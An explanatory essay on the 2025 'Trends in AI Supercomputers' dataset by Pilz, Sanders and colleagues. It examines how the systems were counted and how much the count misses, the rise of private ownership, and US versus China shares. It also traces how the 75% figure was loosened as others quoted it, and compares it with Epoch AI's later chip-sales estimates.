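# James Sanders and co-authors on who owns AI supercomputers: companies, the United States and China

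## How the AI supercomputers were counted

An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialized chips in one place, on which companies, governments and universities train and run AI models. The largest cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Anyone who wants to regulate AI, or to judge how a country is doing in it, would like to know who owns these machines and where they are, but many owners don't disclose this. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 of them from public sources. By 2025, companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, and about 75% of the total was in the United States. How reliable those two figures are depends on what the researchers counted as a supercomputer and how many they missed.

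### The authors and the gap they saw

James Sanders, the second author, was then a data analyst at Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit founded in 2021 that collects data on AI models, chips and data centers. Sanders has since become a research associate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Sanders has also worked as a quantitative trader at Susquehanna International Group and has a mathematics degree from Rice University, according to the CNAS staff profile *James Sanders*.

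The lead author, Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University, studies data centers. Robi Rahman managed Epoch's databases of AI models and hardware, and Lennart Heim, of Epoch and the Centre for the Governance of AI, works on compute (computing power) as a tool for AI governance. Rahman has since moved to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to the author notes on the paper's web summary.

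Sanders and co-authors made a new dataset because the Top500, which has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993, did not suit their purpose. Entry is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to enter because running the list's test, LINPACK, ties up a machine and engineers that could be earning money. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions.

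LINPACK is also a poor measure of AI performance. It tests how fast a computer solves linear equations using 64-bit numbers, while AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar LINPACK scores, 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. But Eagle has AI chips, which Fugaku lacks, and is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Commercial analysts such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia track AI hardware, but they sell their data, usually keep their methods private and give little attention to past years.

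### The units

An AI chip is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Its speed is usually stated in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which means additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. To get the performance of a whole system, Pilz and colleagues multiply the maker's advertised maximum for one chip by the number of chips. Colossus, the system of Elon Musk's company xAI and the largest they knew of in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and came out at 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, had 3.46 × 10¹⁸. (One footnote in the paper makes Summit ten times faster, which contradicts the authors' own table.)

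These performance figures are theoretical maximums. When the authors work out how large a machine a training run needs, they assume that it achieves 40% of the theoretical rate. FLOP/s also doesn't measure everything that makes a chip useful, such as memory speed. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but its memory is so fast that it can match the H100 on some of the work of running a finished model.

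Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but it saves memory and lets most AI chips do more operations per second. AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and has been moving toward 8. Sanders and co-authors use 16-bit performance to calculate trends and shares. Using each machine's fastest mode would have overstated the training performance of some systems from the early 2020s, because few developers then trained in 8-bit mode.

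A system's size in H100-equivalents is its performance divided by that of a single H100, but Pilz and colleagues calculate this in two ways. In their table of leading systems, they divide 16-bit performance by the H100's 16-bit performance. In their country totals, they divide a system's best rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit rate, which is about twice its 16-bit rate. A machine with no 8-bit mode therefore counts for about half as many H100-equivalents by the second method. Epoch AI warns in the dataset's documentation that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement" and works less well for machines from before about 2021.

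### What counts as one AI supercomputer

A system counted if it contained AI chips and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. If a chip was missing from Epoch's hardware database, the authors decided whether it was an AI chip by looking for features such as matrix units, fast memory and support for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The 1% threshold rises with the leading system's performance. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. A company that opened fifty sites with 1,500 H100s each that month would have added nothing to the count.

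The harder choice was where one machine ends and the next begins. The authors weighed four boundaries:

- a single building
- a single campus
- a fixed distance, such as two or five miles
- no distance limit, so that any group of chips able to train a large model together is one system

The authors used the campus as the boundary because the other options were less practical. Counting by building would split machines that run across several neighboring halls. Counting by a fixed distance requires exact locations, which the authors mostly lacked. The last option is arguably closest to what matters, since developers have reportedly trained models such as Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 across several sites, but it requires network details that owners almost never publish.

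Even this was hard to apply, because announcements rarely describe site boundaries. The authors also included systems whose networks may be too slow for large training runs, because an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the system's cost. They therefore measured installed hardware that could train large models, whatever its owners use it for.

### From web search to 470 systems

The team automated most of the searching. A program searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and kept the top 10 to 30 results for each phrase. Further searches paired the term with each country and year. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then extracted the name of every supercomputer from these pages, with the number and type of its chips where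 the text gave them. After merging repeated names, the team had about 2,500 candidates. People checked these by hand, looking up each system's owner, location, chips and starting date.

The team added systems from existing lists, including Epoch's database of notable AI models and the Top500. Top500 entries usually give the number of processor cores, so the authors divided that number by the cores per chip to get the number of chips. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. The authors withhold that part of the method because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports have gone offline or turned into malware. An Epoch employee rechecked more than 500 entries, concentrating on very large systems, outliers and most of the Chinese systems.

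Manual checking could not fill in facts that owners left out. When a company mentioned only "thousands" of chips, the authors estimated a number and recorded their reasoning. Start dates usually come from the first report that a system existed, so many are probably weeks or months late.

The raw dataset had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues first excluded 85 that missed the performance threshold and 14 with other faults, such as chips that did not qualify, which left 726. They then removed 92 possible duplicates, 36 entries that were not clearly single systems, 15 whose existence they rated as less than likely, and 113 that were still only planned in March 2025. The ownership and country shares are based on the remaining 470 systems, 389 of which started up in 2019 or later. The "500 AI supercomputers" in the abstract are a different group, the 501 entries from 2019 onward before duplicates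 and planned systems were removed.

Leaving out planned systems made a great difference. In a later release of the data, Epoch AI listed a rumored Meta campus, with the status "Planned" and the certainty "Unlikely", at 20 million H100-equivalents, while all the working American systems in the paper came to 850,000. The rule on duplicates is more debatable. One of two entries was removed if there was about a 25% chance that they described the same machine, so some real systems were probably removed. When an owner expanded a machine, the older entry was removed once the larger version was running, so the same chips weren't counted twice. The figure of 36 unclear systems does not quite match the 28 given elsewhere in the appendix.

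### How much the count misses

The authors estimate that they captured 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, a fraction they call their coverage. To estimate it, they first compared their count of each type of chip with press and analyst estimates of how many existed.

| AI chip | Public estimate, to end of 2024 | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
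| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800/A800 (for China) | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 1 million | none | 0% |
| Total | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–12.5% |

The second comparison was by company, using reports of how many recent Nvidia chips each one had bought or owned.

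| Company | Public estimate | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 23% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 200,000 | none | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | none | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | none | 0% |
| Total | 2.09–2.47 million | 340,000 | 14–16% |

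The dataset covered about 10% of all chips and about 15% of those at eight large companies. The 10–20% range is a rounded judgment based on those two results, not a statistical confidence interval. The public estimates are also uncertain. The one for TPUs assumes that Google made as many in 2024 as it reportedly did in 2023, and the one for Microsoft assumes that the company kept a 19% share of Nvidia's revenue.

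Some of the percentages don't follow from the numbers beside them. Dividing 830,000 by the production estimates for the H100 and H200 gives 18–33%, and CoreWeave's 57,000 chips are 33% of 175,000. The authors elsewhere give 10% for AWS. That figure may come from AWS's announcement of clusters of 20,000 H100s, since 20,000 is 10% of 200,000, though AWS didn't say whether each cluster stood on one campus. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture much.

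The uneven coverage is a more serious problem. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers and like to advertise large installations, whereas Google had little reason to publicize TPUs that it kept for its own data centers. The search phrases also slightly favored Nvidia, since they named three of its chips and no others.

A third check, against the 25 largest known training runs, gave a better result. For about half of them, the dataset contained a machine that could have done the work, though the authors found official confirmation for only a third. Machines used to train famous models attract more reporting, so this check is weak evidence of how well the dataset covers the thousands of chips that serve ordinary users. The authors also compared their Chinese total with an outside estimate.

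With coverage this low, a single machine can shift the results. Colossus alone accounts for more than a fifth of the American performance in the dataset (1.98 × 10²⁰ out of 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s). If one group of owners holds a share *s* of a dataset's total performance *T*, adding a system with performance *x* to that group raises its share by (1 − *s*) × *x*/(*T* + *x*), while adding it to anyone else lowers the share by *s* × *x*/(*T* + *x*). The dataset's total is about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so a second Colossus would raise the share of a group that holds 75% by between 3 and 4 percentage points if it belonged to that group. It would lower the share by almost 11 points, three times as much, if it belonged to anyone else.

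### After March 2025

The paper's count stops on March 1, 2025. Epoch kept adding systems for some months and renamed the dataset from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters". In the September 6, 2025 version of *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) explain that many of the machines do work unrelated to AI or lack the networking for the most demanding AI jobs.

Sanders used the figures again in January 2026, in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, written with Janet Egan. A new American rule let companies sell China up to half as many of certain AI chips as they had sold in the United States. To calculate that limit, Egan and Sanders had to estimate the American share of worldwide sales. They took shares of 74.4% for the United States and 11.5% for the rest of the world outside China from the supercomputer paper, concluded that roughly 85% of the non-Chinese compute was American,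 and calculated a limit of about 890,000 H200-equivalents. They described the 74.4% as a share of "the world's compute", without mentioning that it came from a dataset covering 10–20% of that compute. They also applied a share from early 2025 to sales up to the end of that year.

Epoch AI had also begun to count chips sold, as well as sites. That method gave a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, compared with little more than one million in the supercomputer dataset of March 2025. By August 2026 Epoch had marked the older dataset as deprecated and was directing readers to its AI Data Centers database, a project led by Ben Cottier that draws on satellite images. In November 2026, Epoch AI's publications page *Ben Cottier* described SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest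 AI data center in the world. The old dataset had listed the full Colossus 2 as a planned system of 550,000 chips.

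## Sorting the total by private and public owner

Pilz and colleagues classified their 470 systems as private, public or mixed. A system was private if a company owned it, and public if a government body or a university did. It was mixed if it had owners from both sectors, or if it was a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government.

The rule does not depend on who uses a machine. Microsoft has a computer in Iowa, cut off from the internet, on which American intelligence agencies use a generative AI model. Epoch AI's data release lists it as private because Microsoft owns it. The release lists a cluster that the Indian state of Telangana was planning in Hyderabad as public, although its users would be cloud customers.

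In 2019, companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By March 2025, companies owned about 80% and the public sector about 15%. Measuring each system by its best rate in 32, 16 or 8 bits, instead of its 16-bit rate, raises the private share in 2025 to about 85%.

Epoch AI later repeated the calculation for May 2025, using the 427 systems for which it knew the sector, the start date and the 16-bit performance.

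| Sector | 2019 | March 2025 | May 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | under 40% | about 80% | 80% (69–87%) |
| Public | about 60% | about 15% | 9% (5–16%) |
| Mixed | small | about 5% | 11% (5–18%) |

Epoch calculated the intervals by resampling its list 1,000 times, drawing systems at random with repeats allowed and recalculating the shares each time. The width of the intervals therefore reflects how much the result depends on a few very large machines. The method can't correct for a type of owner that rarely gets onto the list. Epoch doesn't explain why the public share is lower than in the paper. The private share is the same in both, so the difference is in how the rest is divided between public and mixed ownership.

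### Two ways to compare growth

Two comparisons of private and public growth are easy to confuse because the private figure is 2.7 times a year in both.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading private systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year between 2019 and March 2025 (90% confidence interval 2.5–2.9), while that of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 (1.6–2.2). They excluded mixed public-private systems. If the two sectors had really grown at the same rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time (p = 0.022).

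Companies pulled ahead by buying more chips. In the leading private systems, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.83 a year and performance per chip by 1.65, so total performance grew by a factor of about 3.0. In the leading public systems, performance per chip grew slightly faster, by a factor of 1.75 a year, but the number of chips grew by only 1.11. These figures use each system's highest performance at any numerical precision.

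Epoch AI compared the totals for each sector, adding up all the machines, large and small. The private total grew 2.7 times a year and the public total 1.8 times. These are the rates that determine the shares, and it is easy to check that they fit. In 2019 the odds were about 40 to 60. Each year the private total gained on the public total by a factor of 2.7/1.8, or 1.5, so after six years:

(40/60) × 1.5⁶ ≈ 0.67 × 11.4 ≈ 7.6

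Odds of 7.6 to 1 correspond to a private share of about 88%. This is close to the paper's 84% with the mixed class left out (80 out of 95) and to the 90% in Epoch's later figures (80 out of 89).

The same rates imply that the public total also grew, by a factor of about 34 over six years. The public share fell because the private total grew by a factor of nearly 390.

### From Summit to Colossus

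Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led in 2019 with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Its hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Public machines still led in June 2023, but by June 2024 a Meta system with about 25,000 H100s was ahead. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, whose hardware Pilz and colleagues estimate cost $7 billion.

The largest public machine Sanders and his co-authors knew of was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It is more than 12 times as powerful as Summit and would have easily outperformed the Meta system, but it has only 22% of the performance of Colossus.

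El Capitan cost $600 million, less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus, so the gap in spending is much wider than the gap in performance. Part of the reason may be that American national laboratories get large discounts (Summit's chips were reportedly sold at close to half price). The authors also think their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The performance figures are therefore the better guide to how far the public sector has fallen behind.

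Summit was built for many kinds of science. In the early 2020s companies began to use such machines to train models they could sell, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and the results attracted investors, whose money paid for larger machines. Companies also build more machines than governments, which usually build a few for research. A large technology company may build dozens, because it has to serve millions of users as well as train new models. Because companies own so many systems, they would still have owned about 76% of the performance in the dataset in March 2025 without Colossus.

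### What the missing systems could change

Most of the world's AI computing power is missing from the dataset, and Pilz and colleagues think they found government systems much more reliably than company ones. Governments tend to announce their projects. Companies may want publicity for their largest machines but have little reason to publish the number and size of the others. The true private share is therefore probably higher than 80%.

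An invented example shows how much higher the companies' real share could be. Suppose the dataset contains 80 units of private computing power and 20 of public, and the researchers found 10% of all private computing power and 40% of all public. The real totals would be 800 and 50, so companies would own 94% rather than 80%. For the real split to be even, the researchers would have to have found private computing power at four times the rate of public, which seems very unlikely given what is known about which owners disclose their systems.

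The size of the change since 2019 is less certain. The authors suggest that their data may understate the shift to private ownership, because companies publish less. But if companies were just as secretive in 2019, the split for that year needs the same correction. In the invented example, a recorded split of 40 to 60 would really have been 400 to 150, or 73% private. The private share would then have risen from 73% to 94%, or by 21 percentage points instead of 40. The data would understate the rise only if companies had become more secretive relative to governments, which is possible, but the authors offer no evidence of it.

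The figures for the early years are also uncertain because the authors found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above the later trend. They couldn't tell whether these really were the largest until 2021 or whether they had missed others. Google, for example, could easily have had a large, uncounted fleet of TPUs. Missing machines affect the growth rates less, because if the data cover the same fraction of the total each year, that fraction cancels out when one year is divided by another.

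### Evidence from chip sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset launched in April 2026, also points to a private share above 80%. It estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold and divides them among the buyers, so it doesn't depend on owners' announcements.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how this works for Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total. Nvidia regularly discloses the share of its data center revenue that comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies, and it is usually around half. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split that revenue among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, then compares the results with the companies' capital spending on buildings and equipment. For 2024, the analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Using 11% again for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital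 spending fell during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13%. Epoch also accounts for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay.

Assigning other chips takes less guesswork. Epoch credits Amazon with all Trainium chips and Google with all TPUs, although it plans to revisit the TPU assumption because Google's partner Broadcom intends to sell them to outside customers. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of the company's data centers. It puts whatever it can't assign in a category called "Other". Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs the calculation many times with different values and reports the median.

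By this method, Epoch AI found that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version of the estimate, which still circulates, gave them about two-thirds, up from about 60%. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), in April 2026 Epoch removed a duplicate count of about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips, which it had also included under "Other". The duplicates were about 5% of the total, roughly enough to explain the difference.

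Epoch doesn't divide these owners into private and public, so its 71% is a minimum for the private share and can't be compared directly with the paper's 80%. Chinese companies add a little over 5%. The two xAI data centers in Memphis add nearly 3%, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves about a fifth of the world's AI compute for all other companies, including large cloud providers such as CoreWeave, and for all governments and universities. The public sector would need to own most of that fifth to reach the paper's 15%.

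Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also makes it clearer what the supercomputer dataset missed. It lists Google as the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of which are TPUs. Google's chips made up 2.3% of the performance in the supercomputer dataset. The largest known gap is therefore among private owners, as Pilz and colleagues suspected.

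Unlike the older method, the newer one includes chips that buyers have not yet installed. It counts only purchases from 2022 onward, so it leaves out Summit and other older public machines. Leaving them out hardly changes the private and public shares, because Summit comes to about 3,500 H100-equivalents in a world total of around 20 million.

### Owners and renters

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* added estimates of how much compute five leading AI developers used for research, training and running their models.

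| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
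| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Google owned about three times as much AI compute as OpenAI used, but about half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as its recommendation systems. OpenAI may therefore have had more compute to work with than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

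In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. An ownership table would still list both under their owner, SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI.

The owner is sometimes hard to identify. In the older dataset, Epoch AI named Oracle as the owner of one phase of the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, but noted that Oracle was expected to lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. In the newer data, Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, and warns that outside investors or the data center's developer may own part of what it credits to a technology company.

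Renting moves little computing power out of the private sector, because most rentals are between companies. But use is a better guide than ownership to which companies can train the largest models, because two of the three largest users in the table own almost no computing power.

### What it means for academics and governments

Pilz and colleagues write that one consequence of growing private ownership is that academic researchers have less access to the most powerful machines. Academics have contributed to AI progress and independently examined companies' systems, and both are harder without comparable hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors, who found that academic institutions' share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

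Researchers can rent time on a supercomputer instead of owning one, but Sanders and his co-authors say that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than an academic group can pay. Academics therefore work with smaller and weaker models. Renting has probably become harder since they wrote. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and thought that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. A university that wants a few thousand chips for a month is bidding against companies that spend billions of dollars a year.

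Private ownership also leaves governments knowing less. When the leading machines belonged to national laboratories, a government could learn what they could do by asking its own staff. Companies publish less about their research, so governments may find it harder to follow what new models can do. Governments also lack figures on how much AI hardware is in their own countries, which Pilz and colleagues think makes it difficult to plan a sensible strategy. The low coverage of the paper's own dataset is fairly good evidence that public information won't fill the gap.

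Sanders and his co-authors suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. Governments could also gather intelligence on other countries' computing capacity, which might help them verify a future international agreement on AI.

The spread of renting complicates the reporting proposal. If only owners reported, a government would learn how many chips Microsoft and Amazon have, but not how many of them OpenAI and Anthropic are using. Information about that use currently depends on what the AI companies choose to publish. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in gigawatts of power. To get the same information about the others, a government would have to ask the cloud companies to report their largest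 customers too.

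## Sorting the total by country

At the start of 2019, about 70% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and about 20% was in China. Pilz and colleagues found that China's share rose to about 40% by early 2022 and then fell. In March 2025, the United States had about 75%, China about 15%, and the European Union a little under 5%.

The authors couldn't tell whether China's 2022 peak was real or whether their low coverage had distorted the shares. If it wasn't real, China's share fell by much less than the recorded drop from 40% to 15%, and there is less of a decline to attribute to the restrictions on AI chip exports that the United States first imposed in October 2022. China's computing power also kept growing. Its systems in the dataset totaled 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at the end of 2021 and ten times that in March 2025. China lost share because the American total grew by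 a factor of 30 or more over the same period.

### Hosting, owning and using

Pilz and colleagues assign each system to the country where it is located, so a country's share measures the systems it hosts. They note that some systems belong to companies headquartered in another country, and that cloud customers can use many systems from anywhere.

Epoch AI's May 2025 data release lists each system's country, owner and users in separate columns, and the owner or users are sometimes from a different country than the system. A planned part of a campus in Abu Dhabi is listed under the United Arab Emirates, with OpenAI's Stargate venture as its owner and OpenAI as its user. A planned site in New Jersey counts as American although its owner, Nebius, is based in Amsterdam. France and the Emirates announced a joint investment in a French campus whose listed user is the French AI company Mistral. None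 of these planned sites affected the paper's shares, but each would count toward its host country once it opened.

China's share of AI compute differs across the three measures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China. Chinese companies own just over 5% by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about an eighth, including what its companies rent abroad.

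### How the claim changed in quotation

The looser wording of the US figure began with the researchers themselves. Pilz and colleagues write in their paper's abstract that the United States accounts for about 75% of total performance "in our dataset", but in the conclusion they write that it hosts about 75% of "global AI supercomputer performance". Their web summary uses both "hosts" and "owning" for the same figure. In an abstract for a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, they kept "owning" and left out the reference to the dataset.

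Others loosened the claim further. Haag (2025) described the United States as "controlling an estimated 74 percent of global high-end AI compute" in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note the Federal Reserve published in October, with data to July. Haag mentions the 10–20% coverage only in the small print under a chart, but warns in an appendix that figures on China's high-end compute are unreliable and may be too low because of smuggling. Egan and Sanders left out the coverage in January 2026.

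A month later, the Japanese bank MUFG stretched the figure furthest. Its *The AI Weekly* (2026) states that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute". MUFG cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, labels the data "2025-26 estimates" and doesn't mention the data's coverage. Another chart gives 75% as the American share of the computing power of all data centers, alongside 45% of the facilities and 60% of the capacity. The original figure didn't cover ordinary data centers, which mostly lack AI chips.

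"Controls" is the most misleading of these changes. It could suggest that American companies own three-quarters of the world's AI chips, or that the American government can decide what happens to them, but Pilz and colleagues didn't measure either. American companies own machines in other countries and foreign companies own some in the United States, so the share that Americans own could be higher or lower than the share the country hosts. An accurate summary would be that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the 16-bit performance in a public dataset covering 10–20% of the world total.

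### Five times China's total, or nearly eight

The size of the American lead depends on the numerical precision, so "16-bit" belongs in that sentence. Pilz and colleagues give each country's total in two units.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |

In the text, however, they describe the American total as "almost 9 times larger" than the Chinese one, which neither row supports. In the same sentence they put the American total at 17 times the European Union's, which does match the H100-equivalents (850,000 against 50,000). The 9 is probably a mistake or a leftover from an earlier version of the data.

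The two rows differ because many chips speed up when they switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and others don't. The H100-equivalents in the second row include that extra speed, and one H100 counts for its 8-bit rate, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It is possible to work backward from the second row to see how much each country gains from the switch:

- United States: 850,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.68 × 10²¹, or 1.85 times its 16-bit total
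- China: 110,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰, or 1.15 times its 16-bit total

The American machines mostly use H100s and similar chips, which run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Moving to 8 bits raises the American total by a factor of 1.85 and the Chinese total by only 1.15. The ratio of American to Chinese performance therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 (1.85 divided by 1.15), from 4.8 at 16 bits to 7.7 at 8 bits.

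China's gain may look small partly because of gaps in the data. Chinese announcements often give a system's total performance without naming the chip or the precision. If the authors had only a 16-bit figure for a system, they could not count any faster 8-bit mode its chips had. The ratio of 7.7 could therefore overstate the difference in hardware.

The shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China are based on 16-bit performance. The whole dataset came to a little more than one million H100-equivalents, and by that measure the United States would have had about 80% and China about 10%. The 16-bit shares suit comparisons across the whole period since 2019, while the H100-equivalent shares, which are based on 8-bit performance, may be the better guide for the newest models. Combining China's 15% share with its 110,000 H100-equivalents mixes the two measures.

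### Why the United States leads

Pilz and colleagues think the American lead was "likely a direct result" of companies taking over AI supercomputing from governments and universities. American companies were already best placed to do so. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world's cloud market in 2019, so they had customers, data centers and experience running them. American companies also led in AI development. They helped develop 338 of the 476 notable models in Epoch AI's database and trained 18 of the 25 largest. Countries whose strength had been in public supercomputers, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, became less important.

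The paper's figures only partly fit this explanation. The American share was already about 70% in early 2019, when governments and universities still owned most of the computing power. Companies' share then doubled, while the American share rose by about five percentage points. The United States and China together had about 90% at both the start and the end of the period. Commercial dominance may explain how the United States kept its lead as the total grew many times over, but it can't explain how the country gained that lead.

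It also explains who owns the supercomputers better than where they are. Microsoft could build its data centers in Norway or Malaysia and still be an American cloud company. The authors don't say why American companies built mostly at home. Part of the reason may be that the United States could add data centers faster. Haag reports that it added 5.8 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2024, compared with 1.6 in the European Union and 0.2 in Britain.

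Pilz and colleagues expect the American lead to last mainly because the United States controls the chip supply. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the country also dominates several of the inputs needed to manufacture them. The government has used this position to restrict what other countries can buy. The authors also cite the American lead in cloud computing and AI development, along with official policy. They forecast that the United States would stay ahead for "at least another six years", or until about 2031, but wrote that a shortage of electricity, investment by foreign governments and competition from China could limit its dominance.

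### Electricity

According to Haag, China had about 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity while the United States had 1,293, and in 2024 China added more than 15 times as much as the United States did. Data centers already took 8.9% of American energy use, compared with 2.3% in China.

So far this hasn't stopped the largest American sites from growing. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the leading system would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and one million in June 2027. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated that SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, which works out to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The leading American site had therefore reached the level projected for June 2027 at least half a year early.

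A country with less efficient chips also gets less computing power from its spare electricity. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or roughly 670 chips per megawatt, including cooling. If Horinger's four AI buildings are the same size, the three that are running provide about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt, not counting cooling. China can make up for some of the difference by building more power stations, but it also needs the chips.

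### Foreign governments

In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues wrote that most foreign government projects were small compared with the leading American systems. They added that the United States could refuse to supply chips if a project threatened American dominance.

The plans soon became much larger. Epoch AI's May 2025 release includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 20 times the paper's total for working American systems. It also includes a project by the Saudi company Humain at 1.5 million and the French campus at 1.3 million. Epoch calculated most of these figures from stated power capacity and calls them very rough. The American plans in the release include more than 5 million H100-equivalents each for Meta in Louisiana and the last phase of Stargate in Texas.

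The Gulf campuses may be the most serious threat to the American share of 75%, which is measured by location, but they threaten American companies much less. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and run it with several American companies, and the American and Emirati governments announced the project together. If it opens on the planned scale, the American share of hosting will fall, but American companies will have more computing power to use. The United States is therefore also less likely to cut off the campus's supply of chips.

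### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In its September 2026 report on the company's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and each does on average about a seventh as much arithmetic, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the figure reaches only 6%.

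The main obstacle in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has relied on smuggling and on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch expects it to use up this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because the weaker performance of its chips would limit it by then.

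The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures assume that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which the Council called double the highest public estimates. Epoch now thinks that Huawei did make about that many.

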